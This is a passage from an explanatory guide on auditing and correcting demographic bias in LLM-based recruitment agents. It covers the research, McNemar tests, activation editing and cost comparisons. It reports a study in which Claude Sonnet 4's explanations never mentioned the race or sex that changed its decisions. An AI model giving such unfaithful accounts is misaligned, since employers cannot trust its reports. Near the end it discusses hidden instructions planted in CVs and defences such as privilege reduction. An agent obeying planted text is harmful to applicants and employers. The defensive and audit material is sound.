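Post-training could leave a model's scores alone and still change how the model arrives at them. Yahia and colleagues looked for this in small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, using their activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing text. The experiment had three runs:

1. Run the model normally on both sentences, save the activations and measure the preference for the stereotype.
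2. Add random noise to the word for the group ("Italy"), which weakens the preference.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one activation from the normal run and measure how much of the preference returns.

The result is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

recovered share = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

In OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the noise lowered the preference for gender stereotypes from 0.241 to 0.145, measured as a difference in average log probability. Restoring the first-layer activation for the group's word reversed about 70% of that drop.

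The researchers then put activations from the model before post-training into the post-trained model, and vice versa. If post-training had changed how the model represents these groups, the swapped activations should have worked less well. At the group's word in the first layer, the recovered share changed by at most 0.024, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the weights of the two versions were almost identical to begin with. Their median cosine similarity was between 0.987 and 0.9999, depending on the model, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The noise also removed only about 40% of OLMo's gender preference, so the experiment doesn't explain the other 60%. The experiment is reasonable evidence that post-training didn't rebuild the part examined, in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

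### Two pretrained models crossed with two instruction datasets

Following one model through training shows when a bias appears, but it can't show what would have happened with different post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested that in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using a crossed design like the one for agents. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations, while Flan covers more than 1,000 kinds of language task. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which made 12 models.

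They tested every model for 32 cognitive biases, only a few of which involve social groups. In the anchoring test, for example, the model plays a manager who decides what share of some equipment to allocate. One version of the question first mentions 74%, and the model shows the bias if it picks a higher share in that version than in the one without the number. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the irrelevant detail made no consistent difference.

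The table shows average belief bias scores on logically valid arguments. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

| | Trained on Tulu-2 | Trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The two scores in each column should be similar if the instruction data caused the bias, and the two in each row should be similar if pretraining did. If both mattered about equally, or chance mattered most, there should be no clear pattern. Here the scores in each row are similar, which suggests pretraining caused the bias. But Itzhak and colleagues included this bias because the developers' own versions of the two models already differed on it, so the full set of 32 biases is a fairer test.

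For that, they listed each model's 32 scores as a vector and measured the distances between the vectors:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data. The same was true of six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other teams had fully trained. Pretraining therefore had the larger effect, but the groups overlapped heavily. On a standard measure of separation, where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03.

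Chance also had a large effect on individual biases. Three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2, which differed only in their random seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are.

The experiment may also understate what post-training can do. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Their copies of T5 trained on Flan averaged 0.10 for belief bias, while the developer's fully trained version scored 0.50. All 12 models had only supervised fine-tuning, without the preference tuning that usually follows it in commercial models. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so pretraining data may not explain the whole difference between them.

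Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 showed little belief bias on valid arguments, scoring 0.04 and −0.03 respectively. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. If they are right, a low bias score before fine-tuning is weak evidence that the finished model will be unbiased.

### Larger effects on hiring decisions

The strongest evidence that post-training adds bias comes from models that choose between job applicants. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave each of 29 models 70,800 pairs of invented CVs for 177 occupations. Each CV stated the applicant's sex and race, and whether they had a disability. The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black applicants 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled applicants 6%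 less often than applicants without a disability.

Ten of the comparisons paired a post-trained model with its own pretrained version. In these, post-training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large, and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large.

The pretrained models treated all groups about equally, but this isn't evidence that they were fair, because their choices were nearly random and had almost nothing to do with the applicants' qualifications. Post-training also made the weight on qualifications about three to four and a half times as large, so much of the increase in bias came from the models no longer choosing nearly at random. Relative to qualifications, sex and race came to matter somewhat more, and disability somewhat less.

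Post-training can also remove a bias. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten developers, each with 14 to 35 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 was 7.1 percentage points less likely to pick an applicant with a distinctively Black name, and IBM's Granite 4 was 6.5 points less likely. Afterwards, Gemma was only 0.2 points less likely to pick Black applicants, and Granite was 1 point more likely. But Granite, which had shown no age bias before post-training, became 10 points less likely to pick applicants over 45 than those under 35. Eight of the ten models moved against older applicants, and the average shift across all ten was 3.6 points against them.

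The same thing may have happened over several generations of commercial models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that an early model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. Racial bias first favoured White applicants, then Black applicants, and then moved towards neutral. The study suggests that changes in post-training caused these shifts, but the providers also changed their pretraining data over those years, so the study can't separate the two effects.

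Post-training sometimes shifts a model's outputs for every group but leaves the groups in much the same order. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't give the worker's sex. Each stage of post-training made the model more likely to write about a woman. By the last stage, the odds were 3.14 times those of the pretrained model, which would turn a 50% chance into about 76%. But carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. The instruction data doesn't explain the shift, since it contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated these occupations with men. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly reports that instruction tuning generally raised "expertise"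 scores but hardly changed the order of demographic groups.

### Why the results differ

The sentence studies measure which descriptions a model associates with a group, while the hiring studies measure which candidates it picks. Post-training directly shapes how a model responds to hiring requests. A model could therefore still associate men with carpentry and yet favour a woman who applies for a carpenter's job.

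Yahia and colleagues tried a multiple-choice test, but the smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question, even after post-training, which can make a biased model look neutral. They tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters, but size is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues found demographic effects in models from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters.

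The direction of a bias also depends on the task. All the post-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured women when choosing whom to hire, but all five models in Keita and colleagues' study estimated higher salaries for men. The invented employer's agent ranks applicants and has only their names to go by, so neither result shows which group it favours.

### Whether another model would share the bias

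Yahia and colleagues also compared models that differed in only one respect. Ten versions of Pythia, with 410 million parameters, had different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. Another 25 models, with 1 billion parameters, had different mixtures of training text. The table gives the lowest and highest CrowS-Pairs scores in each set:

| What differed | All pairs | Gender | Age | Physical appearance |
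|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (10 models) | 48.8% to 52.8% | 56.9% to 61.3% | 37.4% to 48.4% | 45.8% to 65.3% |
| Training text (25 models) | 52.0% to 59.7% | 55.0% to 66.6% | 41.8% to 65.9% | 56.9% to 72.2% |

The overall scores are close together, but the scores for single types of bias can be far apart. Some of that spread is probably chance, because the types with the widest ranges have the fewest sentence pairs. Physical appearance has only 72 pairs, so the 19-point gap between seeds is a difference of 14 pairs. Since two models with the same overall score can still differ a good deal on one trait, an employer with a complaint about names should compare models on race and ethnicity and give little weight to a general bias score.

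Developers can't solve the problem by picking a good seed, because the seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs wasn't the closest on StereoSet.

These small models have more in common than rival commercial products do, so they may make shared bias look more likely than it is. But Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. All 20 post-trained models they tested, from five developers, favoured women, and 18 favoured Black applicants. Similar post-training is as plausible a cause as similar pretraining.

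Bone and colleagues measured how such agreement affects applicants. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that person less than half the time against a rival for the same job. If each model independently had an even chance of rejecting each applicant, about 1% of applicants would be systemically excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the pretrained models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

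Most of that increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is partly what an employer wants. But the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones, although the two groups had the same qualifications. If many employers use similar models, they may all reject the same older applicant, and one employer changing its model will do little to prevent that.

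A swap could still make a large difference to the employer's own decisions. All ten post-trained models were biased against older applicants, but the gap ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points. The employer can't tell from the developer's name where a model falls in that range. It should also find out which pretrained model a replacement model is built on, since several companies may sell differently tuned versions of the same one. According to Itzhak and colleagues' results, those versions are the most likely to share a cognitive bias.

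## Testing whether a biased agent can be corrected

An employer doesn't have to replace a biased model if it can correct the agent some other way. To find out whether a correction works, the employer has to measure the bias, apply the correction and measure again, because knowing where in training the bias began doesn't show whether the employer can remove it.

### The counterfactual audit

A counterfactual audit runs the agent on counterfactual pairs and compares the outcomes. For the recruitment agent it has six steps:

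1. Take CVs and job adverts from past vacancies and make two versions of each CV, changing only the name. Use many names for each group, because a single name can also suggest age, class or education.
2. Run each version through the complete agent, with the system prompt, company description, job advert and rival applicants it would have in real use. Put the two versions in separate runs, at the same place in the pile.
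3. Run some CVs several times without changing anything, to see how often the outcome changes by chance.
4. Count how many applicants advance under each name, and compare the gap with a limit set in advance.
5. Apply one correction and repeat the test on fresh pairs.
6. Repeat it in altered contexts, with other adverts, shorter shortlists and other clues to an applicant's background.

The two versions of a CV should be tested in separate runs because comparing equal CVs directly can make a model look biased when it isn't. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine open-weight models choose between equally qualified candidates. When the models had to pick one, they mostly picked whichever came first, and minority candidates appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs,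 and the gap disappeared. The recruitment agent can't declare a tie, so order may affect its real rankings too. Both versions of a CV therefore need to be in the same position in the pile.

Reading the agent's explanations can't replace counting outcomes, because the explanations may not mention the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

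### Two measures of the same gap

Suppose the employer makes 1,000 pairs. Name A suggests one background and name B another, and a CV advances if the agent puts it on the shortlist. These results are invented:

| | Advances under name B | Doesn't advance under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Advances under name A | 210 | 90 |
| Doesn't advance under name A | 40 | 660 |

The selection rate is 30% under name A (210 + 90 out of 1,000) and 25% under name B (210 + 40). The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher:

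25% / 30% = 0.83

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence that a selection method harms a group (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*). The employer's agent passes because its ratio is at least 0.8.

McNemar's test uses only the 130 pairs in which the name changed the outcome. If names made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, with 65 on each side. With *b* pairs favouring A and *c* favouring B, the test statistic is

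χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 50² / 130 = 19.2

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and a value of 19.2 or more in fewer than 1 in 80,000. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and gives 18.5. By either version, the agent is almost certainly treating the names differently.

The two measures give different results because the ratio measures the size of the gap, while McNemar's test measures how unlikely the gap would be by chance. With 100 pairs in the same proportions (21, 9 and 4), the ratio would still be 0.83, but the test statistic would be only 1.9. The ratio also depends on how many people advance. A five-point gap gives a ratio of 0.94 if the rates are 80% and 75%, but 0.5 if they are 10% and 5%.

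The gap and its margin of error are more useful for making a decision than either measure. Here the gap is 5 points, plus or minus 2.2. If a quarter of the employer's 8,000 yearly applicants had names like B, about 100 of them would lose a place on a shortlist each year.

A very small gap can be just as certain. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, changing the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's decision in only 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Of those, 953 favoured the White name and 443 the Black one. The gap is 2.12 percentage points across all pairs, and the test statistic is about 186.

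That study also took two precautions that the employer needs. First, it made four pairs for each job advert, and since pairs from one advert tend to give similar results, it resampled whole adverts to calculate the margin of error. The employer's 1,000 pairs come from 40 vacancies, so it should resample whole vacancies. Second, because the study tested 14 models for racial bias, it also checked its results against a stricter threshold of 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about an even chance of at least one false alarm. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast did not meet the stricter threshold. An employer that tests several traits and several corrections should tighten its threshold in the same way.

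### Testing a correction

Suppose the employer tells the model in its system prompt to ignore names. It tests this on 1,000 fresh pairs, then on another 1,000 with a shortlist about a quarter as long. These results are invented too:

| Test | Advance under both | Only under A | Only under B | Selection rates | Ratio | McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 210 | 90 | 40 | 30.0% and 25.0% | 0.83 | 19.2 |
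| Instruction added | 215 | 62 | 45 | 27.7% and 26.0% | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| Instruction added, shorter shortlist | 40 | 45 | 18 | 8.5% and 5.8% | 0.68 | 11.6 |

The McNemar value of 2.7 in the second row means only that chance could explain the remaining gap. The true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 3.7 points, so if the employer has set a limit of 2 points, this test can't show that the agent meets it. Showing that would take about 4,100 pairs, even if the measured gap fell to 1 point.

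With the shorter shortlist, the agent fails by both measures. The gap in percentage points is smaller than it was without the instruction, but far fewer people advance, so having name B reduces an applicant's chance of advancing by a larger proportion.

The employer should also record the overall selection rate, because an agent that rejects everyone has no gap. Some test CVs should differ in quality to check that the agent still ranks stronger applicants above weaker ones.

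### Other clues, outputs and adverts

An audit that varies only names can produce different results from one that varies other signs of the same background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of bias depended on the sign chosen. It also describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons of names remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did. The employer's agent ranks applicants, so the employer should test its rankings.

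The result of a bias test can also depend on which output the employer examines. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, the models' salary estimates favoured men, but their job recommendations were similar for men and women, with only a slight tilt towards management jobs for men. Their written recommendations used warmer words for women, mostly because the researchers had put such words in the women's résumés. If the recruitment agent writes summaries as well as rankings, the employer should audit both, since recruiters may act on either.

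The wording of a job advert can affect whether a model shows bias, so an audit based on a single advert could miss the bias entirely. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the recruitment company Recruit, had six small open-weight models rate how well jobs suited candidates with the same qualifications. The models rated women lower when the adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. They also rated non-White candidates lower when adverts asked for phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts stated each candidate's sex or race outright, so the effects may be weaker in an agent given only names.

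### Fairness instructions that stop working

Karvonen and Marks give the clearest evidence that a fairness instruction can work in a simple test and fail in use. They wrote four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal treatment. When the prompt contained little besides the résumé, all the models they tested treated the groups almost equally.

They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, and 15 for some combinations of model, instruction and context.

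The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the several phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The employer should look for gaps in both directions, because an instruction written to protect one group may leave a bias against another.

Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in the top-10% test because Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone. An employer that tests its instruction on a long shortlist and later shortens the list could also see the gap return.

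These models are no longer current, and newer ones may do better. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex, without any instruction to be fair. But the study's prompts gave only basic details of each job and didn't limit how many candidates could advance. They were closer to the simple tests that the models Karvonen and Marks tested had passed than to the realistic tests those models had failed.

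An instruction meant to reduce bias can make a very small model's decisions worse. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with invented applicants whose names suggested their race. Their bias score runs from 0, where every race gets the same decision, to 50. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score on hiring decisions from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it that ignoring race was very important lowered the score to 0, because Gemma then rejected every applicant. Llama instead accepted nearly everyone.

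### Bias before and after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) examined whether prompting changes the pattern of a model's stereotypes. They used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and tested which occupation the model matched to the pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", first using the model's word probabilities and then its answers to multiple-choice questions.

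The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four instruction-tuned models. Occupations that leaned male before prompting still leaned male afterwards. Correlations for other traits, measured on a different test, ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

A bias can shrink even when the correlation is high. If a prompt halved the gap for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with an ordinary prompt, although the correlation was 0.94. The result is good evidence that stereotypes keep their direction through prompting, but weak evidence that prompts can't shrink them. Sivakumar and colleagues also don't claim that the first bias causes the second.

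Some of their debiasing prompts did much better than others. These are the average gaps for Llama 3 8B:

| Prompt | Average gap |
|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% |
| General instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% |
| Asking the model to answer again | 29.6% |
| Stating the opposite of common stereotypes about most people in a job | 9.3% |
| Replacing terms with neutral placeholders, then asking again with the originals | 5.7% |

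With the placeholder method, the original pattern largely remained on the three other models, where the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher. Stating opposite stereotypes would also be hard to justify in a hiring tool, because it tells the model something about a group that has nothing to do with the applicant.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested whether prompts could reduce gender bias in hiring. Seven models evaluated 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, yet most of them offered women less pay. Neither asking the models for reasons nor adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion consistently reduced bias, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

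This study deserves less weight than its 2026 date suggests because it grew out of a 2024 thesis and used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. It also calculated bias from *p*-values, which depend on the number of runs as well as the size of the gap, so its results can't show how much each prompt helped.

Asking newer models for reasons had a similar result. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models compared two CVs and from 6.3 to 7.2 when they scored CVs one at a time. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically reliable direction.

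A fairness instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it's a sensible first correction to try. But the evidence gives little reason to trust an instruction that has passed only a simple test.

### Removing names

If the agent was using names to break ties between equal applicants, a filter that deletes names, pronouns and email addresses may be enough to correct the bias.

Once the filter deletes the names, the two versions of a name pair are the same text. Testing them again shows whether the filter works but gives no information about the model. To test the model, the employer needs new pairs that differ in the clues the filter leaves behind.

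Tan and colleagues built such pairs for Singapore. They took 100 CVs without names and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, and sex from activities and hobbies. Across the 18 models, CVs with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally did best, and those with Malay or Indian markers did worst.

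Skills could explain part of this, since a robotics club may be relevant to a technical job. But Tan and colleagues also tested CVs that differed only in the language listed, for jobs that didn't require a particular language. The Chinese-associated version won most often with all four models they tried.

A model can also recognise a candidate's background without using it to score them. Chen and Xiao gave 620 Australian CVs the same language entry and varied only the text about community activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended group in about 76% of cases. They were always right when the clues were obvious, and right 9% to 69% of the time when the clues were faint. Yet the average difference in suitability scores between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

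The two studies differ in country and models, but language may explain much of their disagreement, since only Tan and colleagues varied it. Ranking may also explain some of it, because a fraction of a point hardly matters in a score but can decide who comes first among equally qualified applicants.

Some clues to a person's sex are too subtle for a filter to remove. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German CVs from the same profiles under different names, then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still reliably tell the men's CVs from the women's, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words for each. It was much worse at telling CVs written under German names from those written under Turkish names. An AI-written CV could therefore reveal an applicant's sex even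 if it contained no word that a recruiter would think to remove.

Facts relevant to hiring can also reveal an applicant's background. Karvonen and Marks added a university's alumni network to otherwise anonymous résumés, and models favoured applicants associated with historically Black universities. Deleting every such clue would remove information that a recruiter needs.

### Editing the model's internal activity

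Those who hold a model's weights have a third option besides instructions and filters. They can find the part of the model's internal activity that tracks race or sex and neutralise it while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks did this as follows:

1. Run the model on many texts that differ in the person's apparent race, and save its activations.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, **u**, along which the two groups differ.
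3. Find the midpoint, *m*, between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model runs, move its activations to that midpoint and leave everything else alone.

For an activation **v**, the last step is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *m*) **u**

Suppose the average position along **u** is 4 for one group and 2 for the other. The midpoint is 3, so the edit moves an applicant at 4.5 and an applicant at 1.8 to 3. Later layers can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit at every layer and every word fragment, for race and sex together.

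In four open-weight models, the edit reduced gaps in realistic tests to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The directions came from short artificial texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on the university clues, so it didn't depend on one kind of prompt.

The cost varied a lot between models. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring tests:

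| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to removing bias. That seems doubtful for Gemma 3 12B. The gaps between groups were up to 12 points, so raising every group to the acceptance rate of the most favoured one would hardly explain a 13.5-point rise in the average. An employer using this edit would need to check whether the model had become less selective.

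Earlier results were weaker. Nguyen and Tan found the activity in Gemma 2B that represented race and replaced it with an average over all applicants. This reduced the bias score by 58% for university admissions and 38% for hiring. But when they changed the applicant's profile from a paragraph to a bulleted list, the same edit lowered the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. A similar edit reduced Llama's bias in admissions but not in hiring.

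Changing a model's output also may not remove the underlying information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways of switching the gender represented in Llama 2 7B's activations. With three existing methods, the model's next word usually matched the new gender, but a separate classifier could still recover the original one 89% to 99% of the time. The paper's own method cut this to 63%, but it also removed some information about the person's profession, reducing the classifier's accuracy at recovering it by 6.7 points.

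Like probes, these edits require access to the model's activations, which API customers don't have. Unless the provider makes the edits for them, customers of a closed model have to switch to an open-weight model to use this correction, which means replacing the underlying model anyway.

### General models against a purpose-built one

Another possibility is a model trained specifically to match candidates to jobs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, Match Score, with nine general language models. All the researchers worked for Eightfold, which owns Match Score.

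The researchers used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. They used software to remove names and contact details, and their prompt included an instruction not to judge candidates by protected traits. For each language model, they treated scores around or above the median as a pass and calculated impact ratios between groups. The accuracy column shows the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

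| Model | Accuracy | Lowest ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and sex together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

DeepSeek R1 was the only general model above 0.8 on race, and none was above 0.8 on race and sex together. GPT-4o had an almost perfect ratio by sex and a poor one by race, so an employer that audited only for sex would have missed the racial disparity.

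The company has an interest in the result, but the comparison also favours Match Score in other ways. Match Score was trained on hiring outcomes, while the general models had no training for this task. "Success" meant an interview, an offer or a job, so a model could score well by reproducing recruiters' past preferences. If those recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings, the test would favour it even more.

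The impact ratios don't isolate bias either. The candidates had different qualifications and weren't counterfactual pairs, so some of the gaps could reflect experience or skills. In many groups, more than half the candidates passed, which tends to push ratios towards 1. An employer that shortlists one applicant in ten should expect lower ratios from any of these models.

The results support testing a purpose-built model as a possible replacement, but not buying one based on its vendor's figures. The employer should test the model on its own pairs, using its own job adverts and shortlist length.

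### Signs that a bias is ingrained

A bias is ingrained for practical purposes if the deployer can't bring it within its limit using the corrections available to it. Someone with access to the weights might still be able to. The main signs are:

- In a crossed test, the gap follows the model.
- A fairness instruction reduces the gap on fresh pairs, but the gap returns with a different advert, company description or shortlist.
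- The gap survives the removal of names, on pairs that differ only in other clues.
- The corrections that close the gap do so by accepting or rejecting nearly everyone, or by making the agent worse at telling strong applicants from weak ones.

Human approval may not correct a biased agent's decisions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of a simulated AI. Even when the AI was moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

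Suppose the employer removes names and tests 1,000 new pairs that differ only in memberships and languages. The agent advances 205 applicants in both versions, 84 only in the version associated with name A's group, and 38 only in the other. The gap is 4.6 points, give or take 2.2, so even the low end, 2.4 points, exceeds the employer's 2-point limit. The fairness instruction already failed when the shortlist was shorter. The employer should use these pairs in a swap test before blaming the model.

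## Deciding between a patch, a replacement and withdrawal

The employer has good reason to replace the underlying model if four things are true:

1. The failure survives a clean setup. It still occurs after the employer has ruled out a bad prompt, a wrong template, a damaged copy of the model and a faulty grader.
2. The failure follows the model from one harness to another.
3. The failure outlasts several independent patches on held-out tests.
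4. The failure is markedly rarer in another model that the employer can get, tested in the harness and with the patches it would actually use.

Showing that the current model is at fault isn't enough to justify replacing it, because the alternatives may have the same fault. The fault should also be markedly rarer in the replacement, which means that the difference is larger than the margin of error and large enough to make switching worthwhile.

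The complaint about hidden instructions comes close to meeting all four conditions. In the invented tests, the failure occurred with model 1 in both harnesses and was much rarer with model 2. None of the employer's three patches stayed within both limits. If the employer has already corrected its system prompt, it only has to check that model 2 passes the same held-out and adaptive tests.

The employer should still run a swap test for the complaint about names before it buys anything, because changing the model affects both complaints. A model that ignores hidden instructions but treats applicants less equally would not be an improvement.

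### What to do when a condition fails

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| The failure disappears in a clean setup | Correct the setup and keep the model |
| The failure occurs in one harness, with every model | Repair that harness |
| A patch stays within both limits on held-out and adaptive tests | Keep the patch, and test again whenever the model or a filter changes |
| Every available model fails too often | Restrict what the agent reads and does, leave the decision to a person, or withdraw the agent |

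The last row may well apply to hidden instructions. David C uses a CV with hidden text as an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that the risk may never go away completely, and concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Before withdrawing the agent, the employer can restrict it. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An applicant may describe their own experience but may not see other people's CVs or decide the order of the shortlist. The employer could therefore have the model read one CV at a time and fill in a fixed form with fields such as years of experience and qualifications. Ordinary code or a recruiter would then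 rank the applicants. An applicant could still lie, as on any CV, but a hidden instruction could no longer move them directly to the top.

Leaving the decision to a person helps only if that person doesn't simply follow the agent's ranking. People in one experiment followed a biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time, so recruiters should assess the CVs before they see the ranking. If that takes as long as working without the agent, the employer gains little by keeping it. The employer could also withdraw the agent from ranking applicants but still use it to arrange interviews.

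### A cost calculation

If more than one option is acceptable, the employer can compare their costs. The yearly cost of an agent's failures is roughly

*H* × *A* × *L* + *N* × *R* × *c*

Here *H* is the number of hostile attempts a year, *A* is the attack success rate and *L* is the loss from a successful attack. *N* is the number of ordinary tasks, *R* is the share of them that the agent wrongly refuses and *c* is the cost of each wrong refusal.

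Suppose a recruitment agency runs the same kind of agent for many employers. Each year it handles 200,000 CVs and faces 50 hostile attempts. A successful attack costs it $40,000 in investigations and lost contracts, and a wrong refusal costs $5 because a recruiter has to read the CV instead. These numbers are invented.

| | Patched agent | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 9% | 3% |
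| Wrong refusals | 6% | 1.5% |
| Successful attacks a year | 4.5, costing $180,000 | 1.5, costing $60,000 |
| Wrong refusals a year | 12,000, costing $60,000 | 3,000, costing $15,000 |
| Total cost a year | $240,000 | $75,000 |
| Cost of changing, paid once | None | $120,000 |

The replacement costs $195,000 in the first year, including the cost of switching, compared with $240,000 for the patched agent. It reduces failure costs by $165,000 a year, so the switch pays for itself in less than nine months.

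Which option is cheaper depends heavily on how often people attack the agent. With 10 hostile attempts a year, the patched agent costs $96,000 in the first year and the replacement costs $147,000. Over two years the replacement is cheaper, at $174,000 against $192,000. First-year costs are equal at about 31 attempts.

At 10 attempts a year, the change takes about 21 months to pay for itself, and the new model may not last that long. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down in December 2026, after 16 months. If the old model is close to retirement, though, the agency will have to pay for a change soon anyway, and switching now only means spending the $120,000 sooner.

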